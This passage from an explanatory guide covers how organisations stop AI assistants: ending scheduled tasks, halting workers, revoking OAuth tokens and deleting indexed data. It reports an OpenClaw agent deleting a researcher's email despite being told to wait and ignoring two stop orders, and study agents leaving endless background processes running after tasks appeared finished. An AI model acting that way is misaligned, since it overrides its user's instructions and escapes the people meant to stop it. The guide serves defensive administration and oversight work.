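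Scheduled tasks in AI assistants also need their own stop command, because closing the app, deleting the chat or disabling the feature doesn't necessarily end them, as the earlier examples of ChatGPT and Copilot show. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems, has the same limit as the workflow engines. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, pausing a schedule prevents new runs but does not pause or cancel those already created.

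How to stop a scheduled task in Claude, Gemini or another assistant depends on which computer holds the schedule and which one runs the task. If both belong to the vendor, closing the app or switching off the phone does not stop the task. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, shutting down that computer stops it, though closing the chat window may not.

Vendors often change whether scheduled tasks survive closing the app, deleting the chat or disabling the agent, so a test is more reliable than an old help page. An administrator can schedule a harmless task, such as an email to a test account, for ten minutes ahead and then take one of those actions. If the email arrives, that proves the task survived, but a missing email is weaker evidence that the task was stopped, because scheduled tasks sometimes fail for other reasons.

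### The OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messages. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running it on a Mac mini. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting her email anyway. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of messages.

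Yue ordered the agent to stop twice, in different words, but it continued. In a post on X, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*, she wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini. She ended the deletions by killing all the relevant processes on that computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

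Compaction probably caused the deletions. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary. Yue had tried the agent on a small "toy" inbox without trouble, and Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that she believes the larger inbox triggered compaction. Her instruction to wait was in the chat, so the summary may have omitted it.

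Compaction is a less convincing explanation for the failure of the two stop orders, because they were new. Commenters quoted by Tom's Hardware said that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the plain word "stop". If so, the surrounding program would have acted on that exact word, but a longer message might have reached the model as ordinary text to interpret. The published accounts don't settle this. Either way, a user in a hurry can't be expected to remember the exact wording, and a stop control should work even if the model ignores every message.

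Afterwards the agent saved Yue's instruction as a permanent rule in its memory file, which survives compaction. The rule makes a repeat less likely but doesn't prevent one, because the agent still has permission to delete email.

### Processes left behind after a conversation

Yue could at least see that her agent was running. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that started background processes and left them running after the task seemed to be over. In the study, six OpenClaw agents ran for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine with email, storage that lasted between sessions, a Discord account and unrestricted command-line access. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

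One set of trials tested whether someone other than an agent's owner could get the agent stuck in an endless loop. The person made four attempts, each more demanding than the last.

1. The person asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until nothing changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, reported that the files were stable and stopped.
2. The person asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither script had any condition that would end it.
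3. Ash contacted a second agent, Flux, to compare notes. Flux mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself, but the exchange ended after about six minutes.
4. The person told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages and ask follow-up questions. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill model use. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

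Two of the four attempts therefore left background processes that would run indefinitely. In the second, the person asked what would happen with ten such files. Ash correctly answered that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to kill later, but left the existing ones running and offered to build a larger version.

The study shows that this can happen, but Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not try to estimate how often they occur. The person in these trials was also deliberately trying to cause loops. But OpenClaw's scheduling was unreliable during the study and many scheduled jobs never started, so working software might have left more behind.

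Closing the Discord conversation would not have ended the two scripts, because they ran independently on the virtual machine. Someone shutting down such an agent has to list the machine's running processes and scheduled jobs, remove the jobs and then end the processes. Restarting the machine would end the scripts, but a schedule saved on its disk could start work again. By default, OpenClaw also prompts its agents every 30 minutes to work through a checklist file, so the file needs checking too.

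An agent's promise to stop is no substitute for this. In another trial, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the server. Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied whenever someone new addressed it because it could not block messages or halt its own processing.

Operators can also halt the wrong thing. The loop trials followed an incident in which an owner saw two agents replying to each other, feared an endless loop and took Flux down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages, so blocking that user would have been enough.

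### Half-finished actions

Ending a process can leave a task half done, such as when an order is saved to a database table but never sent to the supplier. Programmers can prepare for this with checkpoints, operations that are safe to repeat, and compensating steps that undo partial work.

A checkpoint is a point where a task can stop cleanly, with a record of what it has finished. A worker that saves its progress after every call can stop after the current call instead of completing the task. If each task makes three calls of about ten seconds each, the eight workers would stop within about ten seconds and make at most eight more calls. Without checkpoints, they could take about 30 seconds and make up to 24 calls. Someone then has to decide whether to resume each task from its checkpoint.

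The record can be wrong about the last call, because a worker may send an email and stop before recording that it did. According to Celery's documentation, a similar problem can occur if a cold shutdown interrupts certain database software while it is saving a change, because the program then can't determine whether the save succeeded.

For this reason it helps if repeating a call does no harm, a property programmers call idempotence. Setting an order's status to "sent" twice gives the same result as setting it once, whereas adding one to a count changes it every time. An example from Celery is a task that adds one to a file count, records the file's details and then copies the file. If it crashes during the copy, the count includes a file that isn't there, and running the task again counts the file twice. Giving an email a fixed number taken from the task makes it safe to repeat, provided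 that the connector won't send two emails with the same number.

Tasks can also run more than once without a shutdown. Kubernetes advises making Jobs idempotent because a CronJob occasionally creates two for the same scheduled time. Celery's optional `acks_late` setting keeps a task in the queue until a worker has finished it, so a task interrupted by a crash can run again. This is useful for tasks that are safe to repeat, but a task that orders from a supplier could send the order twice.

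Some actions need a compensating step, a new action that offsets the old one. The order task could cancel the entry in the table or send the supplier a correction. In what programmers call the saga pattern, each step has its own compensating step, and the program runs these in reverse order if the task can't finish. Temporal doesn't supply compensating steps when a run is cancelled, so the programmer has to write them. Microsoft's *Cancel workflow runs using Lifecycle Workflows (preview)*, which covers a tool that automates changes to staff accounts, specifies that cancellation stops upcoming changes but does not reverse completed ones.

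Compensating steps need a running worker and valid credentials, so they affect the order of a shutdown. An engineer who wants Temporal's cleanup code to run must cancel the workflows and wait for the cleanup to finish before halting the workers. This is reasonable when the code follows fixed steps. If the model chooses the cleanup actions and its choices were the problem, it is safer to halt the workers immediately and have people make the repairs.

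No compensating step can unsend an email, so programmers should end a task with the action that is hardest to reverse. If the task stops early, it will then probably have done only things that someone can correct.

After the example assistant is halted immediately, someone should compare the logs for each of the eight interrupted tasks with the order table, the sent mail and the messages posted to staff. A task that made none of its three calls can go back in the queue if the work is still wanted, and one that made all three only needs to be marked complete. The rest need to be finished or compensated one at a time. The 1,192 tasks that never started need no repair, but some of them may contain the harmful instruction that led to the shutdown. They should stay in storage, with the workers off, until the people responsible for them decide which to run and which to delete.

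## Revoking credentials and outside connections

Halting the example assistant's workers doesn't end its access to other systems. The calendar and the email system still accept its credentials from any program that presents them, including a worker that someone restarts by mistake. Revoking the credentials in those systems ends that access.

### How an assistant gets lasting access

An assistant usually gets access to an employee's data after the employee, or an administrator acting for everyone, approves a list of what it may do, such as reading a calendar. The company's identity system records the approval and issues an access token and a refresh token under OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. The assistant sends the access token with each request. When that token expires, the assistant exchanges the refresh token for a new pair without the employee noticing.

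In Microsoft Entra, the identity system behind Microsoft 365, access tokens last one hour by default. Refresh tokens last 90 days, or 24 hours for apps that run entirely within a browser page. According to Microsoft, each use of a refresh token produces a new one, so an assistant that runs every weekday can keep its access for years after a single approval. The same refresh token can also obtain access to email, calendar and files if the employee approved all three.

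Other credentials belong to a program and involve no employee at all.

| Credential | What it is | How long it works | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | A recorded approval for an app to use certain data | Until someone removes it | Removing the app's permissions |
| Access token | A short-lived pass that goes with each request | One hour by default in Entra | Expiry, or early rejection by services that support it |
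| Refresh token | A longer-lived pass that obtains new access tokens | Usually 90 days in Entra, renewed with use | Revocation |
| Service account | An account that a program uses as its own | Until someone disables it | Disabling it, though tokens already issued may still work |
| API key | A fixed string that identifies a program | Often indefinitely | Revoking it in the system that issued it |
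| Incoming webhook | A web address that accepts messages from programs | Until someone deletes it | Deleting it or changing the address |

When an employee leaves, the personnel department normally tells IT to close the account. Microsoft's *Implement security for workload identities* notes that application identities often have no such formal process. Webhooks are even easier to miss because the address is the secret. If the example assistant posts its 07:00 summary through a webhook, any program that knows the address can post to the purchasing team, and there is no account to disable.

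### Why a disabled account can still have access

Entra digitally signs each access token. The service that receives the token checks the signature and expiry time without contacting Entra, so it keeps accepting the token until it expires, even if an administrator has disabled the account. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) puts this gap at up to 90 minutes, because tokens usually last between 60 and 90 minutes. Microsoft says that having services check every request with Entra would cost too much.

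Disabling the account of the employee who set up the assistant may achieve even less if the assistant has its own service account, API keys or webhooks, because these don't depend on the employee's account.

Changing the employee's password is also unreliable. When users change their own passwords, refresh tokens held by a "confidential client" (a program on a server that can keep a secret) stay valid. The example assistant's orchestrator would be a confidential client. An administrator's password reset revokes these tokens if it is done in the Entra admin center, but not in the Azure portal. The dependable method is to revoke all of the user's refresh tokens explicitly. If the user is a guest from another organisation, an administrator in that organisation has to revoke them.

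### The order of revocation

Microsoft publishes emergency guidance for cutting off a user's access. Entra Diff's *Users Revoke Access* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that a June revision added admin center steps to a procedure that had relied on typed commands. The first three steps below adapt that guidance to an assistant, and the last two deal with keys and consent. In a controlled shutdown, all five come after the workers have halted.

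1. Disable the identity. For an employee, the administrator opens the user's page in the admin center, clears "Account enabled" and saves. For an assistant with its own identity, the administrator disables its service principal, Entra's record of an application. Doing this first prevents the assistant from signing in again for new tokens. If the company also keeps accounts on its own servers, the administrator disables the user there too and resets the password twice, in case the servers are slow to copy the change.
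2. Revoke the refresh tokens. The button for this is "Revoke sessions" on the user's overview page. For many accounts at once, the command `Revoke-MgUserSignInSession` is easier to script. Microsoft also advises disabling the user's registered devices.
3. Deal with access tokens that haven't expired. The choices are to wait, to block the account inside each connected service, or to rely on early rejection where a service supports it. Some web applications issue session cookies of their own, which Entra can't revoke, so someone has to end those sessions in the application.
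4. Rotate the keys. This means issuing a new key and cancelling the old one, and people sometimes forget to cancel. Webhook addresses need the same treatment.
5. Remove the consent. If it stays in place, an employee who signs in to the assistant again may give it new tokens without seeing an approval screen. Microsoft's *Review permissions granted to enterprise applications* covers apps approved by users and by administrators.

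### The hour after 10:00

If the security team revokes the example assistant's refresh tokens at 10:00 and does nothing else, access tokens issued just before then will work until 11:00. In that hour, each of the eight workers can finish 120 tasks, for a total of 960 tasks and 2,880 calls to other systems. This is the worst case, since a token issued at 09:20 would expire at 10:20.

Halting the workers as well would limit the assistant's calls to 24, though it wouldn't stop a thief who has copied a token.

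Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) lets participating services reject an account's access tokens before they expire. Entra notifies these services when an administrator disables the account or revokes its refresh tokens, when its password changes, and after a few other events. Microsoft aims for a near-real-time response but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens (CM0077)* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes Microsoft 365 access tokens as impossible to revoke. That was already too broad, because CAE had been generally available since January 2022.

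Insinuator measured the delays in 2026. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected a token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange, which handles email, often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph, the common API for Microsoft 365 data, took from seconds to several minutes. These figures are rough because there were only three measurements for each combination of service and event. The table applies them to the example assistant, whose workers make 48 calls a minute.

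| Time until connectors reject the tokens | Where the figure comes from | Calls after 10:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | Upper end of the usual range for SharePoint and Teams | 32 |
| 5 minutes | Slow results for Exchange | 240 |
| 15 minutes | Microsoft's warning about delays | 720 |
| 60 minutes | Default expiry without CAE | 2,880 |
| 90 minutes | Longest ordinary lifetime | 3,600, the whole queue |

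Most services don't support the faster revocation times in the table. Insinuator found CAE support in 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens it could inspect. It found none in Azure Storage or Azure Key Vault, where companies keep files and secrets. Other companies currently have no public way to add CAE support to their services. A program must also request a CAE token each time, and Microsoft's own programs often requested ordinary tokens instead. A thief with a stolen refresh token could do the same.

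Coverage is narrower still for an assistant that uses its own identity. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, only requests to Microsoft Graph qualify, and managed identities, whose credentials Azure manages automatically, are excluded. An administrator can mark a qualifying application as compromised with the command `Confirm-MgRiskyServicePrincipalCompromised`. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that this makes Entra revoke the application's access, and that a separate policy can block new sign-ins.

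CAE can also make matters worse, because tokens that support it may last up to 28 hours. Seven of the 33 resources issued such long tokens. Unless something triggers a rejection, a stolen token then works for more than a day instead of about an hour. Microsoft's list of triggering events includes disabling an account and revoking its refresh tokens, but not removing someone from a group, so the first two are better during a shutdown. Setting any value for "sign-in frequency" in Entra's access policies brings the lifetime back to 60–90 minutes.

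### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, also sells a separate sales platform. Drift held OAuth tokens for its connections to customers' other systems, above all Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of what followed, reports that the intruder used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. The intruder then searched the data for further credentials, such as Amazon Web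 Services keys and passwords. On 9 August the intruder also used tokens from Drift Email to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Salesforce and Google described the scale differently. Salesforce wrote of "a small number of customers" in its *Security Advisory* (2025) of 26 August, while Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September that they were affected. The number of organisations that lost data is probably between those 22 and the more than 700 potentially affected.

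The shutdown took more than two weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Action |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce; Salesforce removes Drift from its app store |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disables the connection to Drift |
| 28 August, later | Salesforce disables its connections to all other Salesloft products |
| By 28 August | Google revokes the Drift Email tokens and disables Drift's link to Google Workspace |
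| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline, including the chatbot on customers' websites |
| 7 September | Salesforce restores the Salesloft connections, but not Drift's |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

Taking the chatbot offline would not have stopped the exports, because the intruder sent the stolen tokens straight to Salesforce from other computers, many of them on the Tor anonymity network. Salesforce accepted the tokens because they were genuine. Drift's own traffic came from a known set of addresses, so a rule accepting the tokens only from those addresses would have blocked the requests from other computers.

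Revoking the tokens wasn't enough either. When Salesloft first revoked the Salesforce connections, it asked customers to sign in again, which put new tokens into a system that an intruder had already entered. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, the day Drift went offline. This doesn't prove that anyone stole the new tokens, and Salesloft saw no sign of continuing theft in late August, but it is a good reason to secure token storage before asking anyone to reconnect.

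The first revocation also covered too little. Salesloft initially said that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected, but on 28 August Google advised treating every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers who had used API keys to link Drift to other products had to revoke those keys themselves in each product, because Salesloft could cancel only the OAuth tokens it managed centrally. They also had to replace any passwords and keys that appeared in the stolen records.

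### Note-takers that keep joining meetings

Many people have seen a milder version of this with AI meeting note-takers, which join video calls and write a summary. Suppose an employee tries one for a single meeting and lets it read her work calendar. The vendor's computers check the calendar, find each event with a video link and send a bot to the call. She later deletes the app from her laptop, but the vendor still has a refresh token for her calendar, which renews whenever it is used. The bot joins next week's meeting without her, and a colleague who ejects it removes it only from that call.

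To stop it, she should turn off automatic joining and cancel planned recordings in the vendor's settings while she still has an account there. Then she should disconnect the calendar and remove the app's permissions on her employer's side. Microsoft's *Edit or revoke application permissions in the My Apps portal* is the help page for employees whose company uses Entra. It warns that removing permissions may break some of an app's functions, which is the intent here.

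Removing a meeting bot's calendar permission stops its vendor from reading new events once the last access token expires. It doesn't erase meeting links the vendor has already copied, and a weekly meeting often uses the same link for months, so the host may also need to change the link or admit participants from a waiting room. Recordings and transcripts need a separate deletion request. If the bot still appears, it may belong to another participant who connected a different calendar.

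### What revocation breaks

Revocation doesn't need the agent's cooperation, but other programs may depend on the same credential.

In 2025, Salesforce cut off Salesloft's sales platform along with Drift, although Salesloft had no evidence that anyone had misused the platform. For ten days, sales staff could not import records from Salesforce, their activities did not appear there, and automated rules that relied on Salesforce updates did not run. After the connection returned, Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) told customers that its staff would help each customer reconcile the two sets of data before synchronisation resumed. Salesforce's caution was reasonable, because Mandiant had not yet verified that the platform was separate from Drift.

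Suppose the example assistant sends email through a service account that the payroll system also uses. Disabling the account stops both the assistant's emails and the payslips. An administrator who knows this may hesitate, and each minute of delay allows up to 48 more calls. Revoking a credential can also leave a task half done and the program without the access it needs to finish or undo it.

Disabling an account by mistake takes time to reverse. When an administrator disables an Entra account and immediately re-enables it, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40.

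### A separate identity for each agent

Giving each agent its own identity reduces the damage from revocation. If each of the example assistant's 38 workflows had its own account, the company could disable the one that sends faulty orders and keep the other 37 running. It could also tell from the logs which workflow made each call. But it would have to maintain 38 accounts, so it might group harmless workflows under a shared account and reserve separate accounts for those that send messages, spend money or change records.

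Microsoft has built a version of this called Entra Agent ID. Each agent has an identifier and can have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for it. A template called a blueprint defines each kind of agent. Microsoft's example is a sales assistant deployed separately to several sales teams. An administrator can disable one team's assistant or every agent of that kind.

The agents are only partly separate, because they have no credentials of their own. The blueprint they are made from holds the keys or certificates and obtains tokens for all of them. Disabling one agent leaves the others running, but a stolen blueprint key could expose every agent, and replacing that key affects them all.

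Many agents also act as the employee using them, which Microsoft calls the most common pattern. The token then belongs to the employee, so a rule that blocks agent identities doesn't apply. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* therefore describes three blocking policies, one each for agents using their own identity, agents with a user account, and people signing in to agents. A company needs all three to stop all agents. The instructions create each policy in "report-only" mode, which records what the policy would have blocked without blocking it, so in an emergency someone has to remember to switch the policies on. Even then, the policies only prevent new tokens from being issued.

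Older agents may have no agent identity. Those made in earlier versions of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, can appear in Entra as ordinary applications, so a search for agents would miss them. Microsoft began moving such agents to agent identities automatically in September 2026, according to the AI-written summaries in Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*.

The same summaries describe a trial policy that disables an agent's identity after 90 days without activity and deletes it after 455. This should remove abandoned agents that no longer run, but not one that still runs every morning to do a job nobody wants, because that agent is never inactive. Sponsors can disable such an agent, but only an owner or administrator can enable it again. Disabling is the better first step because deleting a blueprint also removes every agent made from it, and Microsoft allows only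 30 days to reverse the deletion.

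## Stopping indexing and removing what was indexed

Revoking the crawler's credentials stops the example assistant from reading more documents, but the copies it made earlier stay in the index. When the employee asked about the printing contract on Monday morning, the orchestrator found the end date in the index without opening the contract. If someone deleted the original file after the crawler stopped, the orchestrator could still find that date.

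### How a contract becomes searchable

The crawler lists the files it can reach and reads the new or changed ones. Another program splits each file into passages, often a few hundred words long, so that a search can return the clause about the end date instead of the whole contract. An embedding model, an AI model built for this purpose, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The index stores the vector, the passage and a list of the people who may read the source file. Later passes update the entry if the file or its permissions change.

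The embedding model also turns each question into a vector, and the search finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it. Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "When does the agreement expire?" becomes (0.6, 0.8), the contract's end-date clause becomes (0.8, 0.6) and a canteen menu becomes (−0.6, 0.8). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives a score of 0.96 for the clause and 0.28 for the menu. The orchestrator takes the clause if the employee is on its permission list.

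An administrator can interrupt this process at several points.

| Action | What stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the crawler | New files, edits, deletions and permission changes no longer reach the index | Every stored passage, still searchable, with its old permissions |
| Stop the splitting or the embedding model | Newly read files don't become searchable | The existing index, and perhaps unprocessed copies of files in temporary storage |
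| Block updates to the index | Nothing new enters it | The existing index, and a crawler that keeps reading files |
| Block searches | The assistant can't retrieve documents | The whole index, which the crawler keeps current |
| Delete the index | Searches find nothing until a program refills it | Original files, backups, logs and past answers that quoted the documents |

Only the last action removes stored passages, and the crawler will add them back if it is still on. If an administrator deletes the example assistant's index just after 10:00 on Monday but forgets to turn off the crawler, the small pass at 10:15 starts adding changed documents. The full pass at 02:00 on Tuesday then rebuilds the rest.

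### What Microsoft 365 keeps after Copilot is off

Microsoft says that Copilot's semantic index in Microsoft 365 "can't be disabled" and that indexing starts without any action by an administrator. Every Copilot customer has a tenant-level index, which covers the whole organisation and is built from text-based files in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. The index adds new files daily from sites that at least two people can open, and it reflects changes to already indexed files immediately. A user-level index covers a person's mailbox and the documents they work with.

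Microsoft's page on semantic indexing doesn't mention what happens to either index when an administrator disables Copilot Chat. Because indexing is automatic, it is safest to assume that it continues.

It is also unclear whether removing a user's Copilot licence deletes their individual index. When a customer asked this in a Microsoft question-and-answer session (Gilbert, 2023), James Bell of Microsoft answered that the index "is disabled" and that Microsoft would confirm this in its documentation after more testing. Microsoft's current page on semantic indexing doesn't cover licence removal or give a deletion period. "Disabled" could mean that Microsoft keeps the data, so an organisation that needs it deleted should ask Microsoft for written confirmation.

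Removing one person's licence leaves the tenant-level index in place for everyone else. That person may still have access to the index, because in January 2026 Microsoft announced pay-as-you-go use of its Retrieval API for people without a Copilot licence. An administrator has to enable this, and the organisation needs at least one Copilot licence.

It is unclear what happens to the index when an organisation gives up its last Copilot licence. In the original announcement, which Petri reproduced, Microsoft promised that the index would improve search in two of its business subscriptions "whether customers are using Copilot or not". On the current page, Microsoft says in one place that every Copilot customer has a tenant-level index, and in another that it creates one for every subscription.

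Excluding a SharePoint site is better documented. An administrator sets "Allow this site to appear in search results" to "No", which excludes the site from both the semantic index and ordinary Microsoft Search. Microsoft offers no way to exclude it from only one. In its instructions, Microsoft doesn't specify how soon existing entries disappear or whether it deletes them.

A second control, Restricted Content Discovery, hides a site's files from Copilot and organisation-wide search but keeps them in the index. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) explains that the control flags the files so that Copilot ignores them. Removing the files from the index would break functions that depend on it, such as eDiscovery, the search for documents needed in legal cases.

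Restricted Content Discovery is too slow for an emergency at a large site. According to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*, a change can take more than a week to become fully effective on a site with over 500,000 items. The control doesn't apply to OneDrive, where staff keep their own files, and Copilot can still summarise a restricted document that someone has open in Word.

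Until the summer of 2026, restricted files could also appear in Copilot if the user had recently viewed, edited or shared them. *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) reported in August that Microsoft was removing this exception.

Microsoft will retire an older control, Restricted SharePoint Search, by 31 January 2027 and won't transfer its settings (Microsoft, 2026). Sites that organisations have hidden only with this control could then become searchable again.

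Connectors that copy data from outside systems into Microsoft's index have their own controls. Microsoft's *Monitor your connections* defines a "Paused" connection as one whose crawls have stopped but whose data remains searchable. An administrator removes the data by deleting the connection, though the page gives no timeframe for the deletion. If the status changes to "Delete Failed", the data may still be in the index and crawls may still run, so the administrator has to try again. An administrator who closed the page after starting the deletion could easily miss the failure.

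Deleting a document from the outside system may not remove its indexed copy. If a partner or customer built the connector, Microsoft can't detect the deletion until the connector reports it. As of July 2025, Microsoft was developing a full refresh for custom connectors that would remove deleted items from the index automatically, so administrators wouldn't have to send separate delete commands (Microsoft, 2025).

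Disconnecting or disabling one of Microsoft's newer self-serve connectors, which individual employees set up, deletes all the data the connector indexed for that user, according to Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)*. Federated connectors leave nothing in the index to delete because they read an outside system live for each question.

### Labelled documents that chat still found

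Companies can also attach a sensitivity label to a document to stop Copilot from using its contents. In December 2024, Tony Redmond, a longtime writer on Microsoft software, examined reports that some documents with such a label still appeared in Copilot's chat results. He had believed that the label made documents invisible to Copilot. He explained in Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* that his earlier test had misled him because he ran it before the semantic index had taken in his new documents, and that the chat found them once they were indexed.

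The label stopped Copilot from summarising or quoting the documents, but it had no effect on search. Microsoft Search always indexes a file's title and other metadata, so Copilot could show that a document called "downsizing plan" existed. Redmond advised giving sensitive files titles that don't reveal their contents. He also recommended labels that let the author set the permissions on each document, because SharePoint can't index the contents of those files.

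The main finding still appears to hold. Data loss prevention (DLP) policies are now a common way to apply the same restriction, and in 2025 Microsoft said that documents blocked by such a policy were still available in Copilot's citations. Policy changes could take up to four hours to reach Copilot. Microsoft's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026) describes extending the block to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all storage locations, including a user's own computer, but the block still covers only processing, not search. Yet Microsoft's semantic indexing page presents DLP as a way to exclude files from the index, which could lead an administrator to expect the policy to do more than it does.

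The block on contents has also failed. Copilot Chat used emails labelled confidential from people's Sent Items and Drafts folders, which customers first reported on 21 January 2026. Microsoft's service advisory of 3 February, quoted in *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, attributed this to a "code issue". In a forum thread, *Copilot and DLP policy behaviours*, an administrator described tests in which Copilot appeared to process restricted documents despite a policy, although this is one user's account. If a document must stay out of Copilot's answers during a shutdown, removing users' access to it is safer than relying on a label.

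### ChatGPT, Rovo, Recall and Le Chat

Other products differ in what happens to the data they have collected when they are turned off. Rovo is an AI search and chat assistant from Atlassian, the company that makes Jira. Recall saves frequent screenshots on some Windows computers and makes them searchable. Le Chat is the assistant from the French company Mistral AI.

| Product and action | Stops collection? | Hides results? | Deletes what it collected? | Stated deletion period |
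|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: end of synced connectors | Yes | Live access replaces synced results | Not specified | None |
| Rovo: hide an app from search | No, the app stays connected | Yes | No | None |
| Rovo: disconnect an app | Yes, fully after 48 hours for most apps | Yes, though cached data may last 5 minutes | Yes, with exceptions | 30 days |
| Rovo: turn off per-user indexing | Yes | Partly, because results from shared links remain | Yes, unless Rovo also indexed it another way | 90 days |
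| Recall: user turns off saving | Yes | No | No | None, unless the user has set an age limit |
| Recall: administrator turns off saving | Yes | Yes | Yes | When the policy takes effect |
| Le Chat: user disconnects an indexed source | Not for the rest of the organisation | Only for that user | No | None |
| Le Chat: administrator disconnects it | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Scheduled", with no period given |

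ChatGPT's synced connectors copied files and their permissions into an index and kept it up to date. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) announced on 16 October that administrator-managed connectors had been retired, and directed customers to apps that read Google Drive, SharePoint and Teams live. The sync that individual users authorised has also ended, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. Neither page specifies what happened to the existing indexes. A company that used the feature should ask OpenAI whether and when it deleted the company's index.

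Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT also leaves other copies of the app's data. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, the user has to delete chats, saved files and memories separately. If a user deletes a chat that contains data from a Google app, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with some exceptions.

Rovo's deletion periods depend on the type of connection. Atlassian's *Disconnect or downgrade an app from Teamwork Graph* gives the 90-day limit for Google Drive and similar apps that employees connect through their own accounts. Atlassian's *Teamwork Graph data, privacy, and usage guidelines* sets a 30-day limit for apps that an administrator removes. GitHub data stays unless the administrator also uninstalls a separate app, and two other Atlassian products may keep a fixed copy of personnel data from Workday. Some connectors don't pass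 on deletions from the original system, and Atlassian's *Evaluate third-party connectors in the Teamwork Graph* suggests disconnecting and reconnecting these to clear old data.

When an administrator turns off Recall's snapshot saving by policy, Windows also deletes the existing snapshots, according to Microsoft's *Manage Recall*. When users turn off saving themselves, Windows only stops taking new ones. Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* describes deletion as a separate step and lists age limits of 30 to 180 days. If the user hasn't set a limit, Windows deletes old snapshots only when the allotted storage is full. The storage stops filling once saving is off, so the old snapshots could remain indefinitely.

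In Le Chat, an employee who disconnects an indexed source loses access to it, but the index stays because colleagues may still use it. Mistral AI's *What happens to my data if I disconnect a Connector?* warns that an administrator who disconnects the source permanently deletes the index.

### Pausing, freezing or deleting

Pausing an index stops updates but leaves searches on. Freezing it also blocks searches but keeps the data. Deleting it removes the data.

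A paused index can expose documents to people who are no longer allowed to read them. Suppose an administrator pauses the example assistant's index at 10:00 on Monday, and at noon an employee moves from personnel to sales and loses access to the salary files. The file system now blocks her from opening those files, but the assistant can still show her passages from them because the index has her old permissions.

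Microsoft's connectors may carry the same risk. Microsoft uses an access list to decide who can see each connector item, and a paused connection doesn't crawl again until an administrator resumes it. Until then, a permission change in the outside system may not reach Microsoft's copy.

Freezing prevents this only until the service returns. If the example assistant comes back at 09:00 the following Monday and only the full crawl rereads permissions, the employee could find salary passages for another 17 hours, until the crawl starts at 02:00, or longer if it reaches those files late. The administrator should therefore run a full crawl before letting anyone search. As another safeguard, the orchestrator can check in the file system, at every search, whether the person may open each result. This slows answers but doesn't depend on the age of the index.

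Deletion removes the old permissions along with the text, but rebuilding the index takes time. The first sync of a company's Google Drive into ChatGPT took a few hours to a few days, according to OpenAI's *Google Drive app with sync*. A rebuild also needs new credentials for every connector that the security team cut off. Deletion may need a working credential too, because some custom connectors remove items by sending delete commands. The team should keep that credential valid until the commands have finished.

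If an outage will last a few days and nothing is wrong with the index, freezing the index is usually the best choice. Deletion is better when the company is retiring the assistant or when the crawler copied documents it should never have read. In the second case, deleting one source may be enough, although that source may then have to be set up again. To remove unwanted items from a Microsoft connector, for example, an administrator has to delete the whole connection and create a new one with a filter.

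### Keeping evidence apart from live data

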